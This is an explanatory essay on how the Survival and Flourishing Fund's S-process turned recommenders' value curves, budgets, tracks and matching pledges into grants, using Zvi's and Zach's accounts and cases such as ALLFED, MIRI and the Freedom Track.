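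The Main Track gave $1.92 million, or 16% of its money, to eight groups that Zvi's guide classes as regranters or talent programmes. That included $639,000 for MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The Freedom Track gave the same eight groups $154,000, or 5% of its money, with nothing for MATS. Most of the $154,000 went to two small programmes, one of which pays academics modest stipends to move into AI safety. Zvi liked that one because universities already cover most of the cost.

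In 2021, when money was plentiful, he went out of his way to recruit a talent programme, Emergent Ventures India. He was already wary of regranting then, but for a different reason. He distrusted anyone who answered "what would do the most good?" with giving more money or power to people like themselves, and he feared that funds that fund other funds might together accomplish nothing.

The scarcity of funding could end again. In 2025 Zvi marked down the same kinds of work but gave the counterargument that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon be able to sell their shares and donate a great deal. The field would then need more people and projects to fund, which would strengthen the case for training people. Training programs take years to produce experienced staff, so a funder who waits until the money arrives will be late.

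Zvi also disagreed with colleagues about pay. Others on the panel looked hard at salaries and expenses, which is reasonable, since two similar projects are better than one for the same price. He worried more that charities pay too little to attract the best people, or make them waste time watching every expense. The problem is worst for charities working on AI, because their staff could earn far more at AI companies. His example was Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and other subjects, who had been living so cheaply that it hurt his work. Support came quickly once a podcast interview made this known. The case of one famous writer doesn't settle what an ordinary charity should pay, but it shows that having too little money can hurt someone's work in ways a budget doesn't reveal.

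### What "freedom" meant

For its Freedom Track, the Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted applications on free speech that people would actually hear, on other liberties such as privacy and private property, and on the right of separate territories to govern themselves and try different approaches to technology. It reasoned that a search for consensus can neglect a value that the political left or right tends to champion, even when everyone would benefit from it. It therefore wanted reviewers who "specifically espouse that value". The fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) repeats this reasoning unchanged.

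Zvi found the instruction hard to apply. He reasoned that preventing extinction ought to count, because the dead have no freedom, but the rest of the round already covered that. Light rules for AI today might restrict people a little but spare them much harsher rules after a disaster. He thought China's government was very bad for freedom, but left open whether that made racing China pro-freedom. He thought the most pro-freedom act of the previous five years was Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to speed up Covid vaccines, so he did not simply equate freedom with less government.

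At the first meeting he asked how much weight to give freedom, and was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of everything else. Few applications made a strong case on freedom. So he read all of them, backed what seemed the best causes whether or not they had much to do with freedom, and moved the explicitly freedom-focused ones up substantially. He made sure this affected the final grants.

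The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants fits that description. The track's two largest recommendations, of about $350,000 each, went to Global Shield, a policy group concerned with global catastrophes, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Two groups whose work was much closer to the instructions together received $157,000, less than 5% of the track's money. One was the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, and the other organises summits on AI and civil liberties. Neither got anything from the other tracks. In 2021 Zvi had spoken to the Charter Cities Institute and concluded that it wasn't doing what he was looking for, so the instruction may well be why it was funded. A looser definition of freedom would raise the share above, especially if it included work on concentrated power.

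By 2026, according to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the fund had also tried confusing eligibility policies, partly to avoid spending a large fraction of its money on "advocacy". Zach thought these policies wasted evaluation time and risked excluding good projects. Such a policy could conflict directly with Zvi's priorities, since he saw the most value in organisations that influence how governments and AI companies handle AI.

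### When applicants had read the rules

Zvi knew in 2021 that publishing his advice would help people game the process. He published it anyway because secrecy helps insiders most, since they can ask a friend how the process works.

Three years later, he saw many applications in which a group asked for far more than it had ever spent and told a legible story linking itself to credible people, with no visible risk of harm. This was more or less what he had told applicants to do. He didn't regret the advice, but he had to watch for imitation and adjust his evaluations. As part of those evaluations, he went through the applications separately to judge whether each request was a reasonable size.

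His essay can't have caused all of it. Nearly every organisation in the field was trying to expand in 2024, and a growing group with respectable backers would have written much the same application without his help. A recommender reading only the form can't easily tell that group from one that has studied the advice. The quickest way for recommenders to find out is to ask someone they trust, which brings back the insider advantage that publishing the rules was meant to reduce.

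## How judgments became numbers

In 2021, applicants benefited from asking for a lot of money because the software calculated grants from recommenders' value curves. Recommenders couldn't directly enter an amount, such as $200,000, for a group.

### Three settings and a straight line

In 2021 a recommender shaped each curve with three settings: how much good the first dollar would do, how many dollars the applicant could use before more money became worthless, and how much the line between those two points curved. The line was straight by default, so the value of each additional dollar fell at a constant rate.

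Suppose the first dollar is worth *v* and value reaches zero at *L* dollars. After *x* dollars, the next one is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*L*). The recommender's money keeps going to this applicant until some other use of it looks better. Call the value of that other use the bar, *b*. In 2021 the other use was probably often "hold", the stand-in for saving the money. Setting *v*(1 − *x*/*L*) equal to *b* gives the size of the grant:

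*x* = *L*(1 − *b*/*v*)

If the bar is half of *v*, the applicant gets half of *L*. A group that asks for $200,000 gets $100,000, and a group with a credible plan for $1 million gets $500,000, even if the recommender thinks equally well of both.

The smaller group gains more from a higher *L* than from more enthusiasm. If the recommender doubles *v*, the group's grant rises to $150,000. If the group persuades the recommender to double *L* instead, it gets $200,000, which it could not have reached at the original *L*, however high *v* was. This is why Zvi advised applicants to ask for a lot. Even a thin story, such as not having to raise money next year, would let a recommender enter $400,000 for a group that only had plans for $200,000.

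That trick is imprecise because the bar depends on the other applicants and on the recommender's budget. If the bar drops to a quarter of *v*, the same group gets $300,000, or $100,000 more than it has plans for. It may then feel pressure to spend the extra money, since donors tend to stop giving to organisations that save it. The 2021 panel told a few grantees not to hurry, but Zvi had no idea whether this would work.

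Recommenders could also use the third setting to draw a curve that stays high and then plunges just before $200,000, which gets the group nearly all of that amount. Zvi considered such an extreme curve a hack, and rather dishonest if you took the numbers seriously, because the recommender was dictating a grant instead of describing what the money would do. He decided to describe the value of money as accurately as he could and accept the resulting grants, and he thought his colleagues did the same.

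But the settings made it hard to describe an organisation accurately. Many organisations can use a certain sum well and could spend more, but would get little from the extra money. Their true curve has a step in the middle, and in 2021 recommenders had no way to draw one. Zvi saw the point of smooth curves, which force people to be concrete and correct some of their instincts. He was also suspicious of very sharp steps, since an organisation rarely knows what its other donors will give. Still, he thought the adjustments available to recommenders fell far short of cancelling the reward for large requests. He later regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, the mathematics group, and blamed the default curve and Topos's request for only a reasonable amount.

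### Curves made of segments

By 2024 recommenders could build a curve out of several straight segments. Zvi illustrated the difference with an imaginary applicant, Acme, which asks for $500,000 but has a first-rate use for only $100,000. In 2021 asking for $500,000 would almost inevitably have made the first $100,000 easier to get. With several segments, a recommender could value the first $100,000 very highly and put little or no value on the rest. As long as the bar falls between those two levels, Acme gets $100,000 however much it asks for.

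Zvi also made a separate pass through the applications to reward modest requests. He considered whether a group wanted all of its budget from SFF or only part, how many months the money had to cover, and whether the group planned to grow faster than is usually wise. He guessed that asking for more still helped slightly on average, though much less than before, and said it had definitely backfired with at least one recommender.

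Asking for more money probably still helped applicants, because segments only help recommenders who have their own view of how much a group can usefully spend. After a single reading, the amount requested is often a recommender's best clue to that, so it's a natural place to end the curve. A separate pass like Zvi's can reduce this effect, but it may also penalise a group that has honestly worked out that it needs a lot.

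### Numbers too close together

The heights of the curves were a problem too. Zvi argued in 2021 that some estimates of how much good a dollar does at different organisations should be ten or a hundred times larger than others. Nobody on the panel entered differences that large. They more or less ranked the applicants and gave them fairly similar numbers, which he attributed mostly to a wish to seem reasonable or to hedge.

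Entering numbers that are too close together can misdirect a lot of money even when the ranking is right. A recommender might have $500,000 to give and two applicants, each of which could use up to $500,000. Suppose the recommender believes the first dollar does ten times as much good at the better group. If the recommender enters 10 and 1, straight-line curves give the better group about $455,000 and the other $45,000. If the recommender enters 10 and 8, the split is about $278,000 to $222,000, and the weaker group gets almost five times as much as the recommender's beliefs justify.

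Cautious numbers make some sense, because a recommender who has spent half an hour on each of two applicants and thinks one is ten times better will often be wrong. Allowing for that should bring the two estimates closer together. But a recommender who has already allowed for it, and still thinks one group is ten times better, should enter the large difference. Understating the difference matters more when money is short, as it was in 2024, than when a panel can fund most of what it likes.

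Only the ratios between a recommender's own numbers affect how that person's share gets spent, so multiplying all of their curves by ten would send the money to the same places. One recommender's 8 therefore has no fixed relation to a colleague's 8, which makes it awkward to average them, as the synthetic mean recommender does. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote that the weights in this average give each recommender equal influence, which suggests that it rescales the curves so that nobody gains by entering bigger numbers. Rescaling can't restore large differences that recommenders never entered, though.

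In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi described a more basic difficulty from the 2026 round. The value of a marginal dollar had to reflect many conflicting considerations, and he saw no way to avoid this without complicating the process further. For example, a recommender who wanted to give METR only a small endorsement grant, as Zvi did in 2024, would draw a curve that starts high and soon drops. A recommender who thought METR had almost no use for more money would draw the same curve. The software treats the two alike, so a colleague would have to read the notes to learn the reason for the curve.

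### The curves that stopped at $1.7 million

Some recommenders also entered curves that didn't match their views, according to *SFF is very suboptimal*. Zach's clearest example was a smart, experienced colleague in 2026 whose curves all reached zero by $1.7 million. Taken literally, this meant that no applicant could do anything useful with more than that. After Zach objected, the colleague changed the curves to show that some applicants could use more.

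The second 2026 recommender thought they might be the person in question but added that the choice "made more sense in context", without saying what the context was. They may have had their own budget in mind. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated in advance that the six Main Track recommenders would direct a total of $10–20 million. The low end is $1.67 million each, so a Main Track recommender who expected about that much could not have given a single applicant more than $1.7 million anyway.

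This is only a guess from the arithmetic. If it's right, the reasoning was understandable but wrong, because the curve has to cover everything an applicant receives in the round, including money from other recommenders. Once they had given an applicant $1.7 million, this recommender would have added nothing, however good the applicant was.

Few grants come near that ceiling. In the fund's published tables for 2024 and 2025, only one recommendation is above it, $2.035 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025. But the end of a curve can affect much smaller grants. If the curve is a straight line and the bar is at half of *v*, an applicant whose curve ends at $1.7 million gets $850,000, and one whose curve ends at $3.4 million gets twice as much.

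Zach caught this case because the same limit applied to every applicant. He believed that in several other cases a recommender's curves clearly didn't represent their views, at least until he intervened. Most of the problems, he wrote, were more subtle. A curve that falls somewhat too fast for one applicant looks like an ordinary opinion, so colleagues have little reason to question it.

### Matching pledges

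Since 2025, matching pledges have added another calculation between a recommender's opinion and the grant. SFF wants to favour applicants whose grants will bring in money from other donors, so the software raises their curves. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, it works like this:

1. The software calculates what each applicant would receive if there were no matching.
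2. It uses the recommenders' curves to add up how much good that money would do.
3. It repeats the sum with the expected outside donations included.
4. It divides the second total by the first to get a "leverage multiplier", which is 1 for applicants without a pledge.
5. It multiplies each recommender's curve for the applicant by that number and allocates all the money again.

For example, an applicant whose curve is a straight line that reaches zero at $400,000 might get $100,000 without matching. Suppose it instead asks for the full $100,000 as a pledge of $1 per outside dollar, and everyone expects it to raise $100,000 from outside. The outside money does somewhat less good than the first $100,000, so the total good rises by 71% instead of doubling. The software then raises the whole curve by 71%. If the bar stays the same, the recommended amount rises from $100,000 to $225,000.

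If the applicant set its fundraising target at $100,000, only $100,000 of the recommendation is a pledge. The other $125,000 is an ordinary grant that the applicant gets without raising anything. So the promise of outside donations can bring an applicant a good deal of money that does not depend on those donations. The real increase would usually be smaller, because other applicants' curves rise too and the round has a limited budget.

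A recommender who wants the result to reflect their views has to understand all of this. Zach guessed that most of his colleagues didn't, since SFF explained the details only at the very end. He also expected that several had kept the default matching settings, which he thought might be systematically wrong. One number in the calculation is the share of its pledge that an applicant will probably claim. If that number is too high for a group with few other donors, the group gets a boost for money it won't receive. Zach offered no evidence about what his colleagues entered. He had the impression that almost everyone agreed the implementation was a mess, and Ethan didn't defend it in his reply.

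Even a correct estimate of outside donations may exaggerate what the pledge achieves. SFF counts donations promised before the pledge existed, as long as the money arrives afterwards, and the donor doesn't need to have heard of the pledge. Some of this money would have come anyway. A former SFF applicant made the same point in a comment on *Lightcone Commons*, and admitted being confused about how matching worked despite having had a pledge.

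These settings matter because matching pledges made up $9.71 million, or 28%, of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025. Habryka has dropped the special calculation from his platform. His evaluators treat a pledge as ordinary evidence about how much good a grant will do, so they have to judge for themselves how much of the outside money is new.

### Budgets that arrive last

The funder sets the recommenders' budgets last. He draws a value curve for each recommender, showing how much good he expects from trusting them with more money. In 2021, the largest amount directed by a recommender was about twice the smallest, or three times if you count money they returned for later rounds.

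A twofold difference can determine whether an applicant gets any money. The table shows what a recommender working alone would give to three invented applicants, each of whose curves is a straight line that reaches zero at $1 million.

| Applicant | Value of first dollar | Grant from a $600,000 budget | Grant from a $1.2 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $378,000 | $540,000 |
| B | 8 | $222,000 | $426,000 |
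| C | 6 | $0 | $234,000 |

The recommender's opinion of C makes no difference with the smaller budget but shifts $234,000 in funding with the larger one. Recommenders therefore have to draw careful curves even for applicants they may never fund. They also have to allow for their colleagues' budgets, because a colleague with more money may pay for A and free up this recommender's share for C.

In practice, recommenders concentrated on the decisions that looked close. Zvi wrote that the 2021 panel tried to make its other evaluations robust and fixed clear mistakes, but didn't think carefully about numbers that seemed unlikely to matter. That is a sensible way to save time if the final budget is near the expected one, but in 2025 the Freedom Track recommenders directed more than three times the top of SFF's estimate. Much of that money must have gone to applicants, or to parts of curves, that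 a recommender planning for the estimated budget would have had little reason to examine closely.

Zach complained that even recommenders had little idea what each applicant would receive, but he thought this was partly unavoidable if the funder wants to keep control of the money. Evaluators on Habryka's platform face this uncertainty too. They list the order in which they would spend money if they were the only funder, and Habryka tells them to continue the list well past the amount they expect to direct.

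## Where recommenders disagreed

### The arguments of 2021

Zvi disagreed with most of the 2021 panel about whether effective altruism should guide the funding. He worried that the movement had become political and pursued its own measures of success. Most of his colleagues tended to support its organisations, but one shared many of his concerns. The two changed some decisions, but Zvi felt they had failed to get their main points across. He blamed a lack of time and how they had explained themselves.

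Zvi still had "nothing but praise" for his colleagues, given the assumptions they started from. He said they took the job seriously, shared what they knew and helped each other reach independent opinions. A reader objected that calling parts of the movement "deeply wrong" would prejudice people against it. Zvi answered that by "wrong" he meant mistaken, and that something can be unusually good and still get an important matter badly wrong. He compared it to thinking that the NFL is great but handles concussions terribly.

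One applicant wanted to persuade company founders to pledge money to charity, and another wanted to persuade heirs to fortunes to do the same. Zvi found both plans repellent, because he expected them to attract people who want to be the power behind a rich donor. The panel funded neither, as far as he could tell because the expected return was too low. He was glad of the result, but it troubled him that a better return might have got the plans funded. One reader defended the general strategy, pointing out that many entrepreneurs seek money or influence first because nobody will back their projects without it. Zvi replied that such people do more good by building useful companies, and that years of pursuing money and power tend to change what a person wants.

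The panel also argued about whether scientific progress is good. If advanced AI may kill everyone, then anything that speeds up research or economic growth might bring the danger closer. Taken far enough, this argument makes most good things look bad. People even applied it to preventing nuclear war, since a war might stop AI development, although Zvi thought they did so out of habit and didn't really mean it.

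The recommenders settled this disagreement by agreeing to treat science, technology and growth as good, but to value them less because of the worry about AI. Everyone considered work that would speed up advanced AI in particular quite bad. They still had to judge which projects would do that, and whom a project would help. Zvi wanted to favour people doing original work over people turning out papers, and at first he suspected that Ought, which builds AI tools for researchers, would mostly help the second group.

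The recommenders made less progress on indirect harms. They mostly discussed whether a group would do something harmful with the money, but Zvi also worried about how the grant itself would affect everyone else. If a fund rewards work that looks right but achieves little, it will get more of that work. A grant might also lead other donors to copy it without thinking, or tie up people who could do something important elsewhere. Part of his colleagues' field is concerned with "s-risks", the possibility of suffering on an enormous scale, and he thought that concern was a bigger problem at the time than s-risks themselves.

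Zvi always had concerns nobody else would have anticipated, according to a fellow recommender. He may have noticed what his colleagues missed, or some of his concerns may have been too speculative to act on. He acknowledged that a few were probably confused. Almost any grant could have a bad side effect, so a panel that counted every possible one would fund almost nothing. But the panel had no agreed standard for when a concern was solid enough to count.

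### One enthusiast is enough

In the S-process, a recommender who loses an argument over a grant can't stop it. Zvi linked this to the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for the group, so a harmful action can go ahead because one person misjudged it.

The risk grows with the size of the panel. Suppose each recommender has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 47% with six recommenders (1 − 0.9⁶) and 72% with twelve. Real recommenders read the same application and talk to each other, so their mistakes are correlated and the true figures would be lower.

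The 2021 software made things worse because it gave recommenders little way to distinguish a dangerous project from a useless one. A recommender could value either at zero, and a colleague could still fund it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone mildly likes, so requiring broad agreement to solve this problem would defeat the purpose. Zvi sympathised with both sides. He thinks society forbids far too much, but he had recently deleted a remark from one of his Covid posts because others thought it drew attention to something it shouldn't, even though he disagreed with them.

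Recommenders relied mainly on persuasion to stop colleagues from funding organisations they considered harmful. Recommenders had initially planned to fund several such organisations, and many of these ended up with nothing. They had some incentive to listen to each other, since a recommender who ignored everyone else risked a smaller budget from the funder and no invitation to the next round.

For extreme cases, recommenders also had what Zvi called "the ultimatum", but nobody used it. He believed somebody would have if one particular organisation had been about to receive money, and perhaps for one or two others, but he was curious whether it would have had any effect.

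At the start of the round, any recommender could also veto the publication of a grant. The applicant would still get the money, but the fund would leave the grant off its public list. Zvi would have felt obliged to veto the publication of one grant, and of two others that nearly went through. The panel unanimously gave up the veto. Anyone who held it and didn't use it would have appeared to endorse everything on the list, and it would have hidden the grants that outsiders had most reason to examine.

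Zvi would have vetoed one grant, the one to AI Objectives, a project at the Foresight Institute. He accepted that it did some worthwhile research on getting AI to do what people want, but he objected strongly to its political aims. It was the only grantee in the round that he thought did active harm. Some colleagues had a milder worry, that AI safety would become associated with those politics.

Unlike a veto, a disendorsement leaves the grant visible in the fund's published tables, marked with an asterisk, but it doesn't show who objected or why. A missing asterisk is also poor evidence that every recommender was content with a grant. In 2024 the AI Objectives Institute, apparently the same project, received $538,000 ($419,000 from the Fairness Track and $119,000 from the synthetic mean recommender) with no asterisk, even though Zvi was a recommender again. He may have changed his mind,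 the institute may have changed, or he may never have examined the application, since it had no speculation grant and recommenders were free to ignore it.

Zvi proposed letting recommenders enter negative values for projects they considered harmful, and making these values highly visible to the rest of the panel. The other recommenders would decide for themselves how to respond, and would keep track of whether they had changed their minds or were just deferring to someone else's conclusion.

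If the software subtracted negative values automatically, a recommender could exaggerate the danger of a harmless project to block it and shift a colleague's money to something they both liked. Recommenders' curves also have no common scale. Zvi tried to find a formula, but every version he came up with had terrible strategic incentives.

### Letting a colleague pay

Recommenders could redirect each other's money without raising any objection. Late in the round, they could see roughly which grants were coming and how changing their own curves would alter those grants.

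Suppose two recommenders have $500,000 each, and both think the same group is the top priority and could use $500,000. If they enter their honest views, they take turns and pay $250,000 each, which leaves each with $250,000 for a personal favourite. If one marks the shared group down, the other pays the full $500,000 and the first has $500,000 for a personal favourite. If both try this, the group they both like best gets nothing.

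When a colleague was considering a grant Zvi thought harmful, Zvi was most tempted to stop funding a group they both supported. The colleague would then have to give that group more and would have less for the other grant, which would give Zvi a partial veto that nobody could detect.

Zvi decided to enter what he believed and was confident that his colleagues did too. At one meeting, his honesty worked against his own preferences. He asked a question that clarified matters for a colleague, who then gave a large sum to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a regranting fund that Zvi thought should get much less. He felt "a little sick" about it, but considered it an example of the process working as intended. He could only vouch for himself, because even a colleague looking at the curves can't easily tell whether a low value is strategic or reflects a low opinion.

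Zvi suggested removing the temptation to free-ride by having the fund first pay for any organisation that most recommenders would support if each had the whole sum to spend. Only then would money go to individual recommenders, so nobody would lose influence by supporting a popular group. I think this would work reasonably well against free-riding, but it would leave less money for unusual projects that only one recommender strongly supports, and the panel would have to agree on how much each popular group should get. The synthetic mean recommender also rewards broad support, but it has directed only about a tenth of the money.

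In 2024 Zvi came closer to letting others pay when he marked down talent programmes, partly because he expected others to favour them. This makes sense if the others are outside donors, but less if they are fellow recommenders. The software already accounts for what colleagues have given, so a recommender who also lowers the curve for this reason corrects for the same money twice. Zvi stated his reasoning openly and had other grounds, so this looks like an honest adjustment rather than an attempt to exploit anyone, though the effect on the grants is similar.

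*SFF is very suboptimal* describes the S-process as basically a competition among recommenders to convince the funders. Competition gives them a reason to challenge each other's mistakes, as Zach did with the curves that stopped at $1.7 million. Zvi's account suggests that recommenders also need a good deal of restraint, because the software doesn't penalize those who compete by misstating values.

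### Separate rooms

Restraint and persuasion both depend on recommenders talking to each other, and splitting them into tracks made this harder. In 2024 Zvi attended meetings only with his own track and a few people who ran the process. Twelve recommenders form 66 possible pairs, but only 21 of those pairs share a meeting if tracks of six, three and three meet separately. Recommenders could still contact each other outside the process, but had little time to.

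The Survival and Flourishing Fund doubled the number of people who could each fund a harmful project and weakened the main defence against such projects. A Main Track recommender who thought a Freedom grant was dangerous had no regular meeting where they could tell the person making it. But recommenders' opinions were also less influenced by whoever argued best in a larger group. The fund kept all three tracks in 2026.

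Recommenders publicly disendorsed three of the 168 recommendations that the fund listed for 2024 and 2025:

| Year | Group | Amount | Source of the money | Disendorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Charter Cities Institute | $119,000 | Freedom Track | Two or more |
| 2025 | Ovelle Bio | $667,000 | Main Track ($559,000), synthetic mean ($108,000) | Two or more |
| 2025 | Zig Zag Technology | $30,000 | Freedom Track | One |

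Together they account for about 1.5% of the money recommended in the two rounds. Recommenders may have disagreed about other grants without objecting. Someone has to study a grant before objecting to it, and few people had time to study another track's choices after finishing their own. A public objection may also strain relations with colleagues, even if the table doesn't name the objector.

Ovelle Bio received $108,000 from the synthetic mean, although at least two recommenders objected publicly. If recommenders can't assign values below zero, an objection lowers the average no more than a judgment that the money would do no good. Negative values would have reduced that part of the grant.

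### What the tracks paid for

The counts below, taken from the lists that the Survival and Flourishing Fund published for 2024 and 2025, also show roughly how much the tracks overlapped. A group counts as funded by one track if no other track gave it money, even if it also received money through the synthetic mean.

| Who recommended money | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track only | 23 | 11 |
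| Freedom Track only | 22 | 19 |
| Fairness Track only | 9 | 3 |
| Synthetic mean only | 3 | 0 |
| Two or three tracks | 23 | 55 |
| Total | 80 | 88 |

In 2024, 54 of the 80 entries (68%) got money from only one track, compared with 33 of 88 (38%) in 2025. Much of this drop reflects a change in budgets rather than greater agreement among recommenders. The Freedom Track had more than four times as much money in 2025, so its members could go much further down their lists. They funded 71 entries, up from 43, which meant they reached more groups that the Main Track also liked.

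Tiny contributions also inflate the overlap between tracks. The Topos Institute counts as supported by two tracks in 2025 because the Main Track added $7,000 to the Freedom Track's $211,000.

In 2024, the Fairness Track funded nine groups that neither of the other two tracks funded. Eight of them, including several university labs, had no speculation grant, so a recommender had to bring them in. The other two tracks may never have looked at those eight, in which case their zeros don't reflect their opinion of them.

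The gaps between the Main and Freedom tracks are easier to compare, since both gave money to dozens of groups. In eight cases the difference was more than $900,000:

| Group | Year | Main Track | Share of its money | Freedom Track | Share of its money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2025 | $46,000 | 0.3% | $1,561,000 | 11.2% |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2024 | $1,508,000 | 12.8% | $42,000 | 1.3% |
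| SecureDNA | 2025 | $1,423,000 | 9.5% | $77,000 | 0.6% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2025 | $1,245,000 | 8.3% | $26,000 | 0.2% |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | $1,530,000 | 10.2% | $361,000 | 2.6% |
| Center for AI Safety | 2024 | $1,050,000 | 8.9% | $19,000 | 0.6% |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2024 | $1,037,000 | 8.8% | $8,000 | 0.2% |
| PIBBSS | 2025 | $12,000 | 0.1% | $1,002,000 | 7.2% |

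The shares matter because the Main Track had over three times as much money as the Freedom Track in 2024. The differences are large even after allowing for that.

Not all of the funding gaps between tracks reflect disagreement. The tables show who paid, and a recommender who admires a group will give it nothing if colleagues have already given it enough. Two tracks with identical opinions could therefore differ widely in what they gave. For example, once the Main Track had put $1.4 million into SecureDNA, the Freedom recommenders had less reason to add to it.

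The tracks also had different instructions, but these can't explain much of the 2025 pattern. Applicants could ask to be considered under freedom, fairness, both or neither. Those who chose freedom, alone or with fairness, received $11.82 million from all sources. The Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of it went to applicants who hadn't asked to be considered under freedom.

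The gaps also change from year to year. In 2024 the AI Futures Project got $352,000 from the Freedom Track and $71,000 from the Main Track. In 2025 the Freedom Track gave it almost the same amount, but the Main Track gave over 20 times as much as in 2024. The Freedom Track kept both of its publicly named members, while all the named members of the Main Track were new. This suggests that a track's members influenced its grants more than its theme did.

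### Who had to stay out

Recusals distort the comparison further, and the fund's tables don't record them. MIRI, which has the widest gap, is the clearest example. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, work there. Under the rule that applied in 2021, neither could have funded MIRI or joined the discussion of it.

That left four people who could fund MIRI on the Main Track. They may have thought little of it, or they may have liked it but seen that the Freedom Track was already funding it. The Main Track also gave MIRI nothing in 2024, when neither Bourgon nor Soares was among its named members, though three others were anonymous. So the Main Track recommenders may have had some real doubts about MIRI. The Freedom Track's increase from $54,000 to $1.56 million was probably partly due to a larger budget. In 2024 Zvi had held back because MIRI needed more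 than his whole budget, and the track had much more to give a year later. The published figures don't show how much each of these explanations contributed.

Lightcone may be a similar case in reverse. In 2021 recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and the panel voted on them. Zvi wasn't sure at first that he needed to recuse himself from the decision on Lightcone, but came to agree. He posted a lot on LessWrong, which Lightcone runs, and a close friend worked there. Lightcone also planned to make life easier for a group of people that more or less included him. If he had to recuse himself again in 2025, only two Freedom recommenders could have given it anything.

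He also recused himself from the decision on the Median Foundation in 2021 and thought this recusal was completely necessary. In general, he thought recusals mattered less than one might expect because another recommender can fund the grant instead, but he thought this hadn't fully worked for Lightcone. Another recommender will make up the difference only if they are about as enthusiastic and have money to spare, which is less likely on a track of three than on a panel of six.

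Zvi's own policy organisation, Balsa, received $33,000 in 2024, all from the Freedom Track and only 1% of that track's money. If the 2021 rule still applied, the money came from Nell Watson or the track's anonymous third member. Neither the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table nor Zvi's essay on the round mentions a recusal, but nothing suggests that he directed the money himself.

The arrangement was awkward even with a recusal, because the only two people on the track who could fund Balsa spent the round in meetings with its founder. The nine recommenders on the other tracks gave it nothing. The fund could have left the decision to those nine, who had much less contact with him.

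## Grants they defended, doubted or regretted

In 2021 Zvi gave his opinion of more than a dozen applicants by name. He didn't name some others he had a low opinion of, such as several groups whose papers on AI policy all looked alike to him. He hadn't spent enough time on them to be sure, and he didn't want other donors to copy a mistake. So his named verdicts probably make the applicants as a group look better than he thought they were.

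The table compares some of these opinions with the amounts the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in that round and in two later ones.

| Applicant | 2021, second half | 2024 | 2025 | Zvi's view in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1,417,000 | None | None | Mostly reasonable |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,218,000 | None | $200,000 | Worried, then came round |
| ALLFED | $979,000 | $113,000 | $30,000 | Excited, with doubts |
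| EA Infrastructure Fund | $699,000 | None | None | Far too much money |
| Ought | $542,000 | None | None | Harmful at first, then tolerable |
| New Science | $500,000 | None | None | In favour |
| AI Objectives Institute | $485,000 | $538,000 | None | Harmful |
| Topos Institute | $450,000 | $213,000 | $220,000 | Should have had more |
| Emergent Ventures India | $115,000 | None | None | Recruited it himself |
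| European Biostasis Foundation | $103,000 | None | None | Good enough in a weak field |
| Charter Cities Institute | None | $119,000 | None | Honest, but the wrong fit |
| PrivateARPA | None | None | None | Perhaps wrong to reject it |

"None" means only that the fund's list for that round doesn't include the group, which may not have applied. The table doesn't cover 2022 or 2023.

### ALLFED and the risk of nuclear war

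Zvi wrote most about the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which looks for cheap foods that could keep people alive through a nuclear winter. Other applicants, including one who proposed a show called "Radioactive Road Tripping", wanted to prevent nuclear war, but he thought their plans would have no effect. ALLFED had noticed that almost nobody was preparing to feed the survivors. Zvi's rough calculation showed that ALLFED was a very good investment, even after he multiplied several small probabilities together.

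Zvi was less sure that the food technology would work. He asked people better placed to judge, though he thought he should have tried harder, and they mostly didn't know either. He reasoned that the people who had spotted the problem should get a chance to solve it. Some of his colleagues doubted that ALLFED could grow, or thought it was time for amateurs to make way for academics. Zvi rejected the second argument because he expected academics to work on more expensive foods that would be harder to produce in a crisis. The panel also considered rewarding ALLFED for founding the field, whatever it did next.

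The most awkward concern was about ALLFED's honesty. According to Zvi, ALLFED had averaged a range of survey estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war. A critic objected that every year without a war is evidence for the lower estimates. ALLFED knew about the objection but didn't change its number.

Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk at 1%, another puts it at 5%, and you trust them equally. The average is 3%. If the second expert is right, there is only an 8% chance of getting through 50 years without a war. If the first is right, the chance is 61%. So after 50 peaceful years you should trust the first expert much more than the second:

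| Years without a nuclear war | Weight on the 5% estimate | Risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 76 | 4% | 1.2% |

This also affects forecasts. If you assume a 3% risk every year, the chance of a war within 50 years is 78%. If you allow for either expert being right, it is 66%. Zvi mentioned that a large enough war would have left few people to do the calculation. A peaceful past may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks, depending on how you treat this.

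ALLFED replied publicly that it didn't consider the number a mistake, and that smart people disagreed about it. It had cited a fault tree analysis, a study that breaks an accidental war down into steps, such as officials mistaking a false alarm for an attack and leaders deciding to launch. For steps that have never happened, the study began by treating every probability as equally likely, then updated on the number of times the step could have happened but didn't. After *n* such times, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 8% after 10 and 1% after 100. ALLFED argued that the study therefore already accounted for the decades without such a war, so lowering the risk again would count them twice.

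That is a good answer for the years the study's data cover, but not for the years since or for forecasts of future decades. Zvi had also described an average of survey answers, so the two sides may have had different calculations in mind at first.

Zvi then spent several hours on the phone with David Denkenberger, who leads ALLFED, and exchanged emails with the original critic. ALLFED lowered its estimate to reflect the peaceful years since the data ended, and lowered the risk further for future years. It left out the risk of deliberate war between the US and Russia, and of war with China, to avoid overstating its case. It still found that its work compared well with AI safety. Zvi was satisfied with the correction and no longer worried about good faith.

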